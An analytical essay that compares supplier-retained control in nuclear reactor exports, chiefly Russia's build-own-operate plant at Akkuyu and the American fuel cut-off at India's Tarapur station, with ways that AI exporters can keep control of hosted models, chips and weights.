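# Supplier-retained control in reactor exports and AI exports

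## What exporters can keep control of: reactors and AI models

Supplier-retained control is power that a seller keeps over an exported technology after delivery, through ownership, supply, technical locks or contract. Exporters of nuclear reactors have relied on it for decades. They may own and run the plant in the customer's country (a build-own-operate, or BOO, contract), supply the fuel, or take back the used fuel. Exporters of artificial intelligence (AI) can keep similar control. They can keep a model on their own machines and let customers use it over a network (hosted access), or sell chips that send back signed statements about the software running on them (remote attestation).

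Exporters of reactors and AI services both want customers to have the benefit of the technology without the means to build or release something dangerous. Reactor exporters want to supply electricity without helping the buyer build a bomb, and AI exporters want to supply AI services without giving the buyer a model that it can strip of its restrictions and pass to anyone.

Nuclear material has mass, so inspectors can weigh it, count the fuel rods and notice when some is missing. An AI model is a file of numbers that anyone with read access can copy. Because copying leaves the original in place, an inventory check won't reveal that a copy was made.

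### The nuclear fuel cycle

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that splits readily and keeps a reactor going. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons. The same machines can enrich uranium to either level, and power-station fuel is much closer to bomb material than it looks from the percentages. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and loses none of those 7, it must remove about 844 of the other atoms to reach 4.5 per cent. It then has to remove only about 148 more to reach 90 per cent.

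A factory turns the enriched uranium into fuel, which spends about three years inside the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *A guide*. During that time, some of the uranium-238 atoms absorb a neutron and decay, in two steps, into plutonium-239, which also works in a bomb. Roughly one per cent of the spent fuel is plutonium, mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste. Nobody can make a weapon from the plutonium without first separating it chemically, which is called reprocessing. Some countries reprocess for civil reasons and put the plutonium into new fuel, while others store the spent fuel as waste.

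The weapons risk therefore lies mainly at the two ends of the fuel cycle and less in the reactor. *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, ranks enrichment and reprocessing as the most sensitive steps because getting enough bomb material is the biggest technical hurdle to a weapon. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2018) concludes that a state poses less of a risk if it buys its fuel on the international market and has no enrichment or reprocessing plants of its own. The Center also notes that no step in the cycle is in itself a sign of intent to build weapons. An enrichment plant for fuel uses much the same equipment as one for bombs.

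The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civil nuclear sites, has put figures on how near each material is to a weapon. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. Its "conversion time" is how long it would take to turn that material into metal bomb parts. These are the values in the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms:

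| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20 per cent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as the oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 per cent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

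The times are cautious because they assume that the state has already built and tested every plant it needs. A country with spent fuel but no reprocessing plant would need much longer than three months. The quantities may not be cautious enough. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a builder with low technical skill could produce a 20-kiloton explosion with 6 kg of plutonium, and a highly skilled one with 3 kg.

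### Inspectors and sellers

Until the mid-1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain relied on secrecy and made it a crime to pass on nuclear technology. According to an IAEA booklet from the early 1980s, they could see by the early 1950s that this would not stop other states for long. *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953), the American president's speech to the United Nations, proposed that governments give uranium and bomb material to an international agency, which would guard it and share it out for farming, medicine and electricity. The speech led to the IAEA, although the plan to store and distribute material came to little in the agency's first decades. In 1954 Congress allowed American companies to export nuclear plant and material on condition that the buyer accepted checks.

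At first the seller did the checking. American supply agreements gave the United States the right to examine plant designs, require reports and send its own inspectors. The United States later handed that work to the IAEA, and most other exporters did the same. The checks are now called safeguards, and the IAEA uses inspections, seals, cameras and accounting to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The host country declares what material it has, and inspectors compare its records with what is on site. They check whether a large amount has been taken at once or small amounts over time, and they have to allow for tricks such as dummy fuel assemblies or material borrowed from another site for the day of the visit. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and could draw a conclusion for 175 of them.

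The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Article III requires nearly every country without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, and no party may export such material, or the special equipment for making it, unless safeguards will apply (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It does not mention enrichment, but many governments read it as covering enrichment. An exporter that wants a customer to go without enrichment has to refuse to sell the equipment or bargain for the customer's promise.

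Exporters coordinate those refusals in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India's 1974 nuclear test was one of the events that led them to form it. They agreed on their first guidelines in 1977 and had the IAEA publish them in 1978, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export licences. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016), which 48 governments endorsed, suppliers should show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. If they sell one, they should encourage the buyer to accept supplier involvement or a multinational plant instead of a purely national one. They should transfer established enrichment technology only on terms that keep the buyer from replicating it. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards and the buyer rejects other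 checks, the supplier should be able to ask for its goods back.

These last provisions are forms of supplier-retained control, which works differently from inspection. The IAEA, which has described itself as an "objective international auditor", can inspect and report but cannot stop a state's nuclear activities. If it finds that it cannot verify a state's nuclear material, its director general tells its board, and governments decide what to do. A supplier, by contrast, can withhold fuel without a finding of wrongdoing. It also answers to its own government or shareholders and has no duty to treat customers alike.

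Iran shows how much inspection depends on the host country. It has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the IAEA has been unable to verify the country's most sensitive stockpile since then. The agency puts that stockpile at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At the full 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments accused Tehran of "stonewalling" at the agency's board on 19 November. *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (European Union, 2026)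 insists that Iran has no right to suspend its safeguards agreement. That may well be correct in law, but inspectors still need Iran to let them in.

Inspectors still had some access after the strikes. The IAEA (2025) told its board five months later that they had returned to many of the undamaged sites, and in September 2026 they inspected the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent. The disputed uranium came from Iran's own enrichment plants. Russian supply may not explain the difference in access, though, because the sites closed to inspectors are also the ones that were bombed.

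### Weights, training and chips

An AI model of the kind that companies now export starts as a program with a vast set of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. In training, the program predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a computer measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The computer repeats this over trillions of words. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the finished weights as "essentially the 'knowledge' of the model".

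Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, but running it takes far less computing. The machine turns a customer's question into numbers, multiplies them by the model's weights in a long series of steps, and produces the answer one fragment at a time. This does not use up the weights, so the model works equally well however many questions it answers, whereas a reactor uses up its fuel and needs more.

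Both jobs need AI chips, which are processors that do many multiplications at once and have very fast memory beside them to hold the weights. The largest models do not fit on a single chip, so operators spread them over several. Chips are the part of the AI trade that most resembles nuclear hardware, because they are expensive, only a few factories can make the best ones, and an inspector could count them.

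Weights are harder to control because they are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A connection of ten gigabits a second could transfer it in less than 15 minutes. Anyone with a readable copy and enough chips can run the model without the supplier's filters or logs. They can also train it further until it stops refusing requests, or put it on the internet. Some developers deliberately publish their weights, creating open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

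Export controls can cover AI models as software or technical data, though software already in the public domain is generally exempt. But as SIPRI explains, these transfers are almost always intangible, so authorities see much less of them than of physical shipments and may need digital forensics to prove that one took place. No agency accounts for model weights as the IAEA does for plutonium, and it is hard to see what such an agency would record, since a state could return one copy and keep another.

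Nuclear exporters can also separate the benefit of their technology from the worst of its danger, because the two come from different plants. A country can have a power station without ever owning an enrichment plant. In AI, the same weights supply both the benefit and the danger, but the seller can keep the weights and send the customer only the model's answers.

### Four questions for any arrangement

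Arrangements as unlike as a fuel contract and a locked chip become comparable if one asks the same things of each.

1. What does the supplier hold? It might be title to the power station, the next load of fuel, the only readable copy of the weights, or just a clause in a contract. A clause is worth whatever a court or a government will do to enforce it. Fuel that the customer cannot get elsewhere needs no court.

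2. How long does a cut-off take to bite? The cut-off time runs from the supplier's refusal to continue until the moment the customer's service stops. A freshly refuelled reactor can run for a year or more without another delivery. A company that hosts a model can close an account in minutes. A long cut-off time gives the customer room to find another source, and it weakens the supplier's threat by the same amount.

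3. What does the host country keep if it seizes the installation? With a reactor it keeps a working plant, whatever fuel is on site, and the plutonium in the spent fuel. With a data centre it keeps the chips, and the weights too if it can read them. Time treats these prizes differently. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while a captured model falls behind as developers release better ones.

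4. What substitutes can the host country turn to? It may find another fuel vendor or another AI company, or build its own. Here it matters whether the substitute replaces only the benefit or the dangerous part as well. A country that loses its reactor fuel can burn gas and be no nearer to a bomb. A country that loses a hosted model and downloads an open-weight one gets a service back, and a set of weights with it.

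## Foreign ownership and operation of a nuclear plant

Akkuyu, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, will be the country's first nuclear power station. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, is building four reactors there with a total capacity of 4,800 megawatts, enough for about a tenth of Turkey's electricity. It also plans to own and run them and sell the power for 60 years. *Akkuyu NPP* (Kogay, 2016), presented on behalf of the project company, describes Akkuyu as the first build-own-operate project in the nuclear industry.

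Turkey arrived at this arrangement after an ordinary tender failed. It had invited suppliers from all over the world to compete under a 2007 law, and only a Russian company made an offer. In November 2009 Turkey's highest administrative court suspended the rules of the competition, and the tender collapsed. The two governments kept negotiating and signed a treaty on 12 May 2010. Opposition members of the Turkish parliament's foreign affairs committee objected that the treaty was a way round the court. They also pointed out that the 2007 law required a design with at least five years' operation behind it, and nobody had yet built this one. Their dissent appears beside the government's own account of the agreement in TBMM's *Türkiye Cumhuriyeti Hükümeti ile Rusya Federasyonu Hükümeti Arasında Türkiye Cumhuriyetinde Akkuyu Sahasında* (2010), the committee's report on ratification. (TBMM is the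 Turkish abbreviation for the parliament.)

Signing a treaty instead of a commercial contract gave Russia some legal protection. Under Turkey's constitution, a treaty in effect has the force of law, and nobody can challenge it before the Constitutional Court. The main opposition party challenged the ratifying law instead, but the court unanimously rejected the case, holding that it could not review that law without also reviewing the treaty (Anayasa Mahkemesi, 2012).

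### The terms of the 2010 agreement

A Turkish joint-stock company, now called Akkuyu Nükleer, owns the Akkuyu plant. The agreement allowed companies authorised by Russia to hold all the shares at the start and requires them to keep a combined stake of at least 51 per cent, according to the lawyers' summary in IFLR's *Nuclear power developments*. Early on, Rosenergoatom, the Rosatom company that would operate the plant, held 92.85 per cent and four other Russian firms held the rest, according to a presentation to an IAEA meeting. Turkish construction firms agreed in 2017 to buy 49 per cent, as World Nuclear News' *Turkish consortium to buy into Akkuyu project* reported, but the sale never went through. Rosatom held 99.2 per cent in 2022, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Akkuyu NPP retains legal services to help with construction company dispute*.

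The project company pays for construction and bears the risk. Turkey provides the land for free, and its state electricity trader promised to buy part of the output for 15 years at an average of 12.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour. It agreed to buy 70 per cent of the power from the first two reactors and 30 per cent from the other two, which is half the plant's output because all four are the same size. With the reactors running at 90 per cent of capacity, Turkey would pay about $2.3 billion a year, or $35 billion over the 15 years. The company has to sell the other half on the market. After the purchase period, Turkey receives 20 per cent of the company's net profit for the rest of the plant's life, which the TBMM report puts at about 45 years. The dissenters complained that the price was above the Turkish average.

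According to the presentation to the IAEA meeting, the Russian side's duties include running the plant and training Turkish personnel. The government told parliament that the plant would train and employ Turks as far as conditions allowed. A list of parliamentary questions published by TBMM includes one on whether Turkey will be able to operate the plant without Russian personnel.

Under Article 12(1), quoted in Bilezikçi Pekar's *Turkey's Nuclear Power Plans and Nuclear Fuel Cycle Options* (2014), the project company gets its fuel from suppliers under long-term agreements. The clause names no country, so the Turkish energy ministry maintained that it expected Russian fuel but that there was "no legal obligation for it". That is true, but Turkey has little freedom over the choice of supplier, because Rosatom owns both the project company, which makes that choice, and TVEL, which makes the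 fuel.

**Waste and decommissioning.** Article 12(2) allows Russia to reprocess spent fuel of Russian origin if the two governments make a separate agreement, so the 2010 text by itself does not oblige Russia to take anything back. Article 12(4) makes the project company responsible for radioactive waste and for dismantling the plant. The company pays 0.15 US cents per kilowatt-hour into each of two funds for these purposes. If it pays that rate on all the electricity it sells, each fund would receive about $57 million a year from four reactors at 90 per cent of capacity, or $3.4 billion over 60 years before interest. The funds matter because the company will have little other income once the reactors close. The dissenters objected that the agreement left unclear who would be responsible for the waste after dismantling.

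IFLR reports that disputes go to arbitration in The Hague and that either side can end the agreement on a year's notice.

### What Rosatom decides and what Turkey decides

Rosatom's shareholding in the project company, Akkuyu Nükleer, lets it choose the company's managers, contractors and equipment. In 2022 Akkuyu Nükleer dismissed the Turkish construction firm IC İçtaş, which had shared the main building contract with a Russian partner, and gave the work to TSM. Daily Sabah reported that TSM was owned by three Russia-based companies and that Akkuyu Nükleer did not explain the change. IC İçtaş accused Rosatom of trying to "reduce Turkish corporate presence". Akkuyu Nükleer's chief executive replied that the number of Turkish firms and workers would keep rising.

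Once the reactors run, the operator will also plan the shutdowns for refuelling, control access to the fuel and staff the control room. It could take a reactor off the grid within minutes, much faster than a fuel supplier could cut off power. The agreement gives Turkey some protection by requiring the company to make up any shortfall from the contracted amount with electricity from elsewhere. But the dissenters in the TBMM report pointed out that the text set no penalty for failing to do so.

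Turkey keeps a state's powers over a company on its soil. The plant needs Turkish licences at every stage, and Turkish inspectors can enter it. Bilezikçi Pekar recounts that the environment ministry turned down the company's first two environmental impact assessments. The energy regulator's licence to generate electricity runs for 49 years from 15 June 2017, according to Azernews' *Turkey grants 49-year electricity generation license to Akkuyu NPP Contractor* (2017), so it expires in 2066. A reactor that starts in 2027 would have about 20 years of its planned life left at that point, and Rosatom would need a renewal.

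A regulator needs expertise to use its powers well, and Turkey had never run a nuclear power station. The ministers Sechin and Yildiz (2010) outlined the deal in *Joint Statement of the Vice Prime Minister of the Russian Federation*. They proposed that Russia help train Turkey's nuclear regulator and update its rules, which meant the supplier would help prepare the body that would supervise it.

Article 5(5) goes further than ordinary regulation by requiring Turkey's consent on the project company's corporate governance, including the distribution of shares, limits on their transfer, the appointment of directors and the funding of the project. The stated purpose is to protect national interests in security and the economy. The government's summary for parliament said share distribution needed the consent of both states, while the quoted clause mentions only Turkey's. The difference is small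 in practice because Russia controls the shares and can decline to sell them.

The clause became news in 2025, when Middle East Forum's *Turkey Weighs Forcible Takeover of Russian-Built Nuclear Power Plant* presented a communiqué of 23 February from the energy minister, Alparslan Bayraktar, as evidence of contingency plans to seize control. The minister's quoted words do not mention a takeover; the journalist Abdullah Bozkurt, who wrote the article, inferred the plan. Bayraktar wrote that Turkey's interests in the company's management "are safeguarded by the intergovernmental agreement", whether or not the company had a local shareholder, and that the plant would "continue to operate under Turkish oversight".

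The consent clause lets Turkey block a new director or a new shareholder, but it does not transfer any shares or let Turkey run the plant. Turkish investors would hold 49 per cent if they bought every share on offer. A Turkish majority would require Russia to agree to change the treaty, or Turkey to act outside it.

In an earlier argument, Anastasia Zoteeva, then chief executive of the project company, said that the plant belonged to Russia. According to bianet's *Energy Minister Bayraktar*, the minister replied that Akkuyu was a Turkish company and a project "entirely under Turkey's control". Zoteeva was right about who owns the shares, and Bayraktar was right that Turkish law governs the company, but "entirely" is hard to reconcile with a board that Rosatom's people dominate. The Middle East Forum article lists four directors, of whom three are Russian and the other is a former head of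 the French utility EDF.

### Turnkey contracts and minority stakes

Most reactor exporters keep much less control than a foreign owner-operator does. Under a turnkey contract, the supplier builds the plant, tests it and hands it over to a local owner. Russia finished Iran's Bushehr plant on roughly these terms and handed its operation to an Iranian company in 2013. Rosatom still supplies fuel and technical help but has no vote as a shareholder.

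The Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) holds a minority stake in the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates. It won the contract to build the plant's four reactors in 2009, and in 2016 it took 18 per cent of both the company that owns the plant and the company that runs it. The Emirati state nuclear company kept the other 82 per cent of each. KEPCO's share of the profits gives it a reason to care how well the plant runs for decades, but the Emirati side can outvote it.

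| | Bushehr, Iran | Barakah, UAE | Akkuyu, Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Turnkey | Minority stake | Build-own-operate |
| Supplier's share | None | 18 per cent | At least 51 per cent; 99.2 per cent in 2022 |
| Operator | Iranian company | Company with an Emirati majority | Company with a Russian majority |
| Supplier's main income | Construction price, then fuel and services | Construction price, services and a share of profits | Electricity sales |

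Rosatom has also been a minority owner, in a planned Finnish reactor. A Rosatom official quoted by World Nuclear News called the Turkish arrangement "the opposite". In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Finnish-controlled project company cancelled the contract. Turkish shareholders could not have done the same at Akkuyu, because they can hold at most 49 per cent of the votes. The Turkish state could still give notice under the treaty, but it would have to reach a financial settlement for a half-built power station.

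### Delays, sanctions and the state of Unit 1

The government told parliament in 2010 that the first reactor would be running in about ten years. The date later moved to 29 October 2023, the Turkish republic's centenary. IAEA (2020) recorded a plan to have all four reactors running by the end of 2026. In February 2025 Bayraktar expected the first to be running by the end of that year.

As of mid-November 2026, none of the reactors had started. Workers had loaded 163 dummy fuel assemblies into Unit 1 by June, according to World Nuclear News' *Dummy fuel successfully loaded in Akkuyu 1* (2026). These have the weight and dimensions of real fuel but contain no nuclear material. The next major step was the hot tests, which bring the equipment to working conditions using an outside heat source. Rosatom planned to begin the tests in July and load real fuel in the autumn, according to Hürriyet Daily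 News' *Akkuyu NPP's Unit 1 launch set for fall 2026* (2026), but on 16 November the plant was still preparing for the tests. Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, then hoped to load fuel in December and deliver electricity in January or February 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026).

The first reactor is more than a year late under the agreement's schedule and about six years late against the forecast given to parliament. The agreement aimed for it within seven years of the company receiving all its construction permits, and Turkey did not issue the construction licence for Unit 1 until 2018.

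Sanctions account for part of the recent delay. German export restrictions kept Siemens Energy from delivering equipment for the substation that connects the plant to the grid, and the project company had to order replacements from a Chinese firm. Paying for the work also became difficult. OSW, a Warsaw research institute, reported in September 2025 that the Russian and Turkish presidents had reached a preliminary deal on financing. Its analysts thought the most likely arrangement was that Turkey's state gas company would pay what it owed for Russian gas directly into Akkuyu Nükleer's account in Turkey, out of reach of sanctions. Russia would still be paying for the plant, but a Turkish state company could withhold the money.

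This would not solve the shortage of components, and OSW considered it crucial for Rosatom to find a partner. Rosatom has been trying to sell the 49 per cent. Nuclear Engineering International's *Rosatom seeks Akkuyu investors* values the plant at $25 billion, which would make the stake worth about $12 billion. Likhachev described confidential talks with interested Turkish parties in November 2026. Turkey has to approve any buyer, so the consent right in Article 5 has proved useful for a reason unrelated to a takeover, since Rosatom needs the money and cannot get it from an investor whom Ankara dislikes.

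### Whether ownership adds anything to inspections

The IAEA will inspect Akkuyu regardless of who owns it, because Turkey is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Turkey must declare the fuel and admit the inspectors even though a Russian-owned company handles the fuel.

Rosatom adds people on site around the clock. To remove fuel from a reactor of this type, the operators must shut it down, open the vessel and lift out the assemblies under water, each holding about half a tonne of fuel. Rosatom's staff would notice, but the IAEA's cameras and seals would also reveal the removal. However, the staff can also refuse to remove the fuel. A government that wanted to divert fuel would first have to win over the operators or replace them, and either would take time and attract attention.

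I would put less weight on this than exporters might like.

The safeguard works only while Russia wants it to, because Rosatom's staff answer to Moscow and have no duty of their own to warn the IAEA. It would also disappear if Turkey expelled them, which is when it would matter most.

Owning a power station also gives Rosatom no say over an enrichment or reprocessing plant that the host country builds elsewhere. In 2014, Bilezikçi Pekar described Turkey as keeping its enrichment options open, though it had taken no definite steps towards any fuel-making technology. The Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing, but they did so in a 2009 agreement with the United States, seven years before KEPCO bought its shares.

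### What Turkey could do with a seized plant

Akkuyu is the first nuclear plant held under a build-own-operate contract, so there is no precedent for a host country seizing one. Turkey could easily take the site, because the plant stands on Turkish land and the company has its headquarters in Ankara. Russia could then go to arbitration in The Hague, and it might also invoke its investment protection treaty with Turkey. Such treaties usually require a state to pay compensation for what it expropriates, but an award would not restore Russian operation of the plant.

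Running the plant would be harder than seizing it. Turkey would need a trained crew, spare parts and the designer's help with faults, for a type of reactor it has never operated. Each reactor would also need 42 new fuel assemblies a year, according to the environmental assessment for Akkuyu, so a seized reactor could run for perhaps a year before the shortage became serious. Turkey would also become responsible for the waste and the dismantling, which the project company now has to pay for.

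Akkuyu will have no spent fuel, and so no plutonium, until Unit 1 starts. The fresh fuel that Rosatom delivered in April 2023 is low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Once a reactor is running, the assessment's figures imply that it will produce about 22 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At one per cent plutonium, that contains roughly 220 kg, or about 28 of the IAEA's significant quantities. To use any of this plutonium in a bomb, Turkey would have to build a reprocessing plant and either deceive or expel the inspectors.

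Under Russian ownership, the dangerous material stays in the host country, and a Russian company controls it for as long as the host tolerates the arrangement. Only shipping the spent fuel abroad would change what the host could obtain by seizing the plant.

### The owner's exposure

Rosatom has put billions of dollars into the Akkuyu plant, which it cannot move. In what economists call the obsolescing bargain, an investor can set terms while the host country still wants its money, but loses much of that power after investing. Before 2010 Russia could have abandoned the project at little cost. Now it needs Turkey to license the reactors, connect them to the grid, approve new shareholders and pay for the electricity over 15 years.

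This makes it expensive for Russia to use the plant as a threat. One reactor at full power produces 28.8 million kilowatt-hours a day. At the agreed price, the 70 per cent that Turkey has promised to buy from Unit 1 is worth about $2.5 million. Rosatom would lose that amount, plus its earnings from selling the rest, every day it kept the reactor off for political reasons. A shutdown would also give Turkey a good argument for taking over the plant, and alarm other countries thinking of buying one from Rosatom. Turkey would have to replace the electricity, probably in part with gas, much of which it also buys from Russia.

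A company that hosts an AI model in its own country is in a much safer position than Rosatom, because it can close a foreign customer's account and use the same chips to serve someone else the same day. If it builds the data centre in the customer's country, it faces some of Rosatom's risk, because the building, power supply and chips are then within the host government's reach.

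## Control through fuel supply

A supplier can sell a reactor outright and still influence whether it runs, because the reactor will need new fuel within a year or two. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry off heat and to slow the neutrons that split uranium. Ordinary water also absorbs some of those neutrons, and natural uranium contains too little uranium-235 to make up for the loss, so the fuel must contain enriched uranium, which few countries produce for export. Some other reactors use heavy water, which absorbs far fewer neutrons and lets them run on natural uranium. A country that has such a reactor, its own uranium and a fuel factory can make its fuel without enrichment.

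A factory turns the enriched uranium into pellets, seals them in metal rods and fixes the rods together in a bundle called an assembly, which is made for one reactor design. An assembly for the Tarapur power station in India, for example, holds about 140 kg of uranium at three enrichment levels. A new manufacturer has to design and test its own version and get it licensed, which usually takes years.

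Every 12 to 18 months, operators shut the reactor down and replace the most depleted fuel assemblies, often a quarter to a third of the core, with a fresh batch called a reload.

### How long a refusal takes to work

Suppose a supplier refuses all further deliveries today. The reactor is 9 months from its next refuelling, and the operator has one reload in store, enough for 18 months. The plant can run for 9 months on its current fuel and 18 on the reload, so it stops 27 months from now, or slightly later because refuelling takes some weeks. Each extra reload in store adds 18 months.

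The operator can also run the reactor at lower power. At 60 per cent of full power, the same fuel lasts about two-thirds longer but yields no more electricity in total.

| Reloads in store | Cut-off time at full power | Cut-off time at 60 per cent power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 15 months |
| One | 27 months | 45 months |
| Two | 45 months | 75 months |
| Three | 63 months | 105 months |

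A customer with three reloads in stock has more than five years to replace the supplier, so the supplier has to keep that stock small for a threat to stop deliveries to work. A company that hosts an AI model does not have this problem, because its customers cannot stockpile answers to questions they have not yet thought of.

### What the United States and India promised in 1963

Tarapur lies about 60 miles north of Bombay. General Electric built its two reactors, which had a combined capacity of about 380 megawatts. The governments' agreement on the plant came into force in October 1963 for 30 years. The agreement appears in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971).

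Under Article II, the United States would sell India all the enriched uranium Tarapur needed. India would buy it only from the United States and run the plant on nothing else, except material produced from that fuel. The total could not exceed 14,500 kg of uranium-235, not counting anything India sent back. That is nearly 30 times the 487 kg in each annual shipment India was requesting by the late 1970s. The article also limited India's stockpile to enough fuel to fill both reactors, plus whatever more the station needed, "in the opinion of the Parties", to run efficiently and continuously.

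In return, India accepted safeguards, which the IAEA took over in 1971. It promised not to use the material for atomic weapons or any other military purpose. It owned the fuel, but could reprocess it in India only after both governments had determined that safeguards would work at the reprocessing plant. India also put on record that it accepted checks on the American equipment because Tarapur would run only on American fuel. That wording supports India's later argument that the two sides' obligations depended on each other.

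### The 1974 test and the 1978 law

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that had most likely used some American heavy water, according to a State Department fact sheet in the Senate hearing record *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). None of the plutonium came from Tarapur. India had promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. In 1970 the United States had told India in writing that it did not accept explosives as a use of American material.

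The Tarapur agreement had the same gap. It defined an atomic weapon by its "principal purpose", so an explosive for digging canals might not have counted as one. The State Department's *Export License Application Analysis* (1980) records that, after the test, the United States obtained a written assurance that India would use the Tarapur material only for the needs of the station.

Congress went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978. Under the Act, a country that was not a recognised nuclear power could receive American nuclear fuel only if the IAEA inspected all its peaceful nuclear activities, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. India allowed inspectors into Tarapur and other plants that used foreign material, but not into several that it had built itself. India said it would open those when every other state, including the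 nuclear powers, did the same.

The Act allowed some time for negotiation. The condition applied to licence applications filed after 10 September 1979, and to earlier ones if the first shipment was due after 10 March 1980. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, decided on licences. The president could override a refusal, and Congress could reverse that decision by a vote of both houses.

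### The shipments slow down and stop

Deliveries were disputed even before the Act. In late 1975 India's agent applied for two export licences, and three American groups, including the Sierra Club, challenged them before the NRC (Environmental Law Reporter, *Environmentalists Attack NRC's Nuclear Fuel Export Licensing*, 2011). In April 1978 the commission split 2–2 over a shipment of 7,638 kg of uranium. Carter approved it himself, arguing in his message to Congress that a refusal would undermine efforts to persuade India to accept full inspections (White House, *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*). The NRC licensed a further 16,804 kg in March 1979.

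Two more applications, from September 1978 and August 1979, became the first serious test of the law. Each was for 19.9 tonnes, about a year's supply. On 16 May 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license them because the grace period had ended and India still had plants closed to inspectors (*Memorandum and Order*, 1980). The State Department replied that India had applied in time and that the US government had caused the delay.

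Carter approved both shipments on 19 June. The House of Representatives voted 298–97 to block them, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), which wrongly says that India had made its bomb from earlier fuel shipments. The Senate sided with Carter six days later, so the approval stood.

India received only one of the two shipments. In April 1981 its foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament that American officials could offer no hope of further supplies under their law and had suggested "an amicable termination" of the agreement (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). India applied for another annual shipment that September. The NRC formally refused it more than five years later, in a letter from Peterson (1986).

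NRC staff estimated that, without another delivery, the fuel in India could keep one Tarapur reactor running until December 1982 and the other until May 1983, assuming that each reactor would take 60 new assemblies, run for 12 months and then shut down for 3. The cut-off time in June 1980 was therefore 30 to 35 months, and each annual shipment would add 15. The staff also found that the scarcest grade of uranium limited the number of assemblies India could fuel. With one more shipment, India would have enough uranium of the lowest enrichment for 575 assemblies but enough of the highest for only 402.

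The State Department found that the fuel factory in Hyderabad, the only source of assemblies for Tarapur, had no fresh uranium left and was running on recycled scrap at about 20 per cent of capacity. The Tarapur reactors had been running at about 60 per cent of full power since early 1977, a loss of about 150 megawatts, and industries in the region had to accept power rationing. The shortage was part of the reason the reload was 60 assemblies rather than the optimum of 85. The NRC's estimate of 30 months therefore applied to a plant that was already short of fuel, although NRC staff suspected that a lack of storage space for spent fuel was also limiting the reactors' output.

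### Who broke the agreement

Rao argued that the 1963 agreement had the force of a treaty and that a 1978 law could not change it retroactively. He told parliament that some of the delays were so long that they "almost amount to default". In a letter to the NRC, the State Department (1980) reported that India would meet its obligations as long as the United States met its own.

The text of the agreement favours India on this point. Article V made American exports of equipment subject to "applicable laws, regulations and licence requirements", but the promise of fuel in Article II had no such qualification. Article VI allowed the United States to suspend the agreement if India broke its guarantees, and the State Department told the NRC in 1980 that India had kept them.

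American critics replied that India had broken its word first. Senator John Glenn, who chaired the Senate hearing, pointed out that India had tested a device despite the American warning. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, accused Indian officials of lying about the foreign material in it. These were good reasons to distrust India but not evidence of a breach at Tarapur, because the promises in question were part of the deals for the Canadian reactor and the heavy water.

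Glenn also argued, more narrowly, that a refusal in 1980 would not breach the agreement, because it promised only as much fuel as the station needed and, by the NRC staff's count, India could wait for the next shipment until February 1982. He added that the United States had no obligation to the Hyderabad factory, which had not existed in 1963. His reading of the stockpile clause was reasonable, but it could justify a delay of only 20 months.

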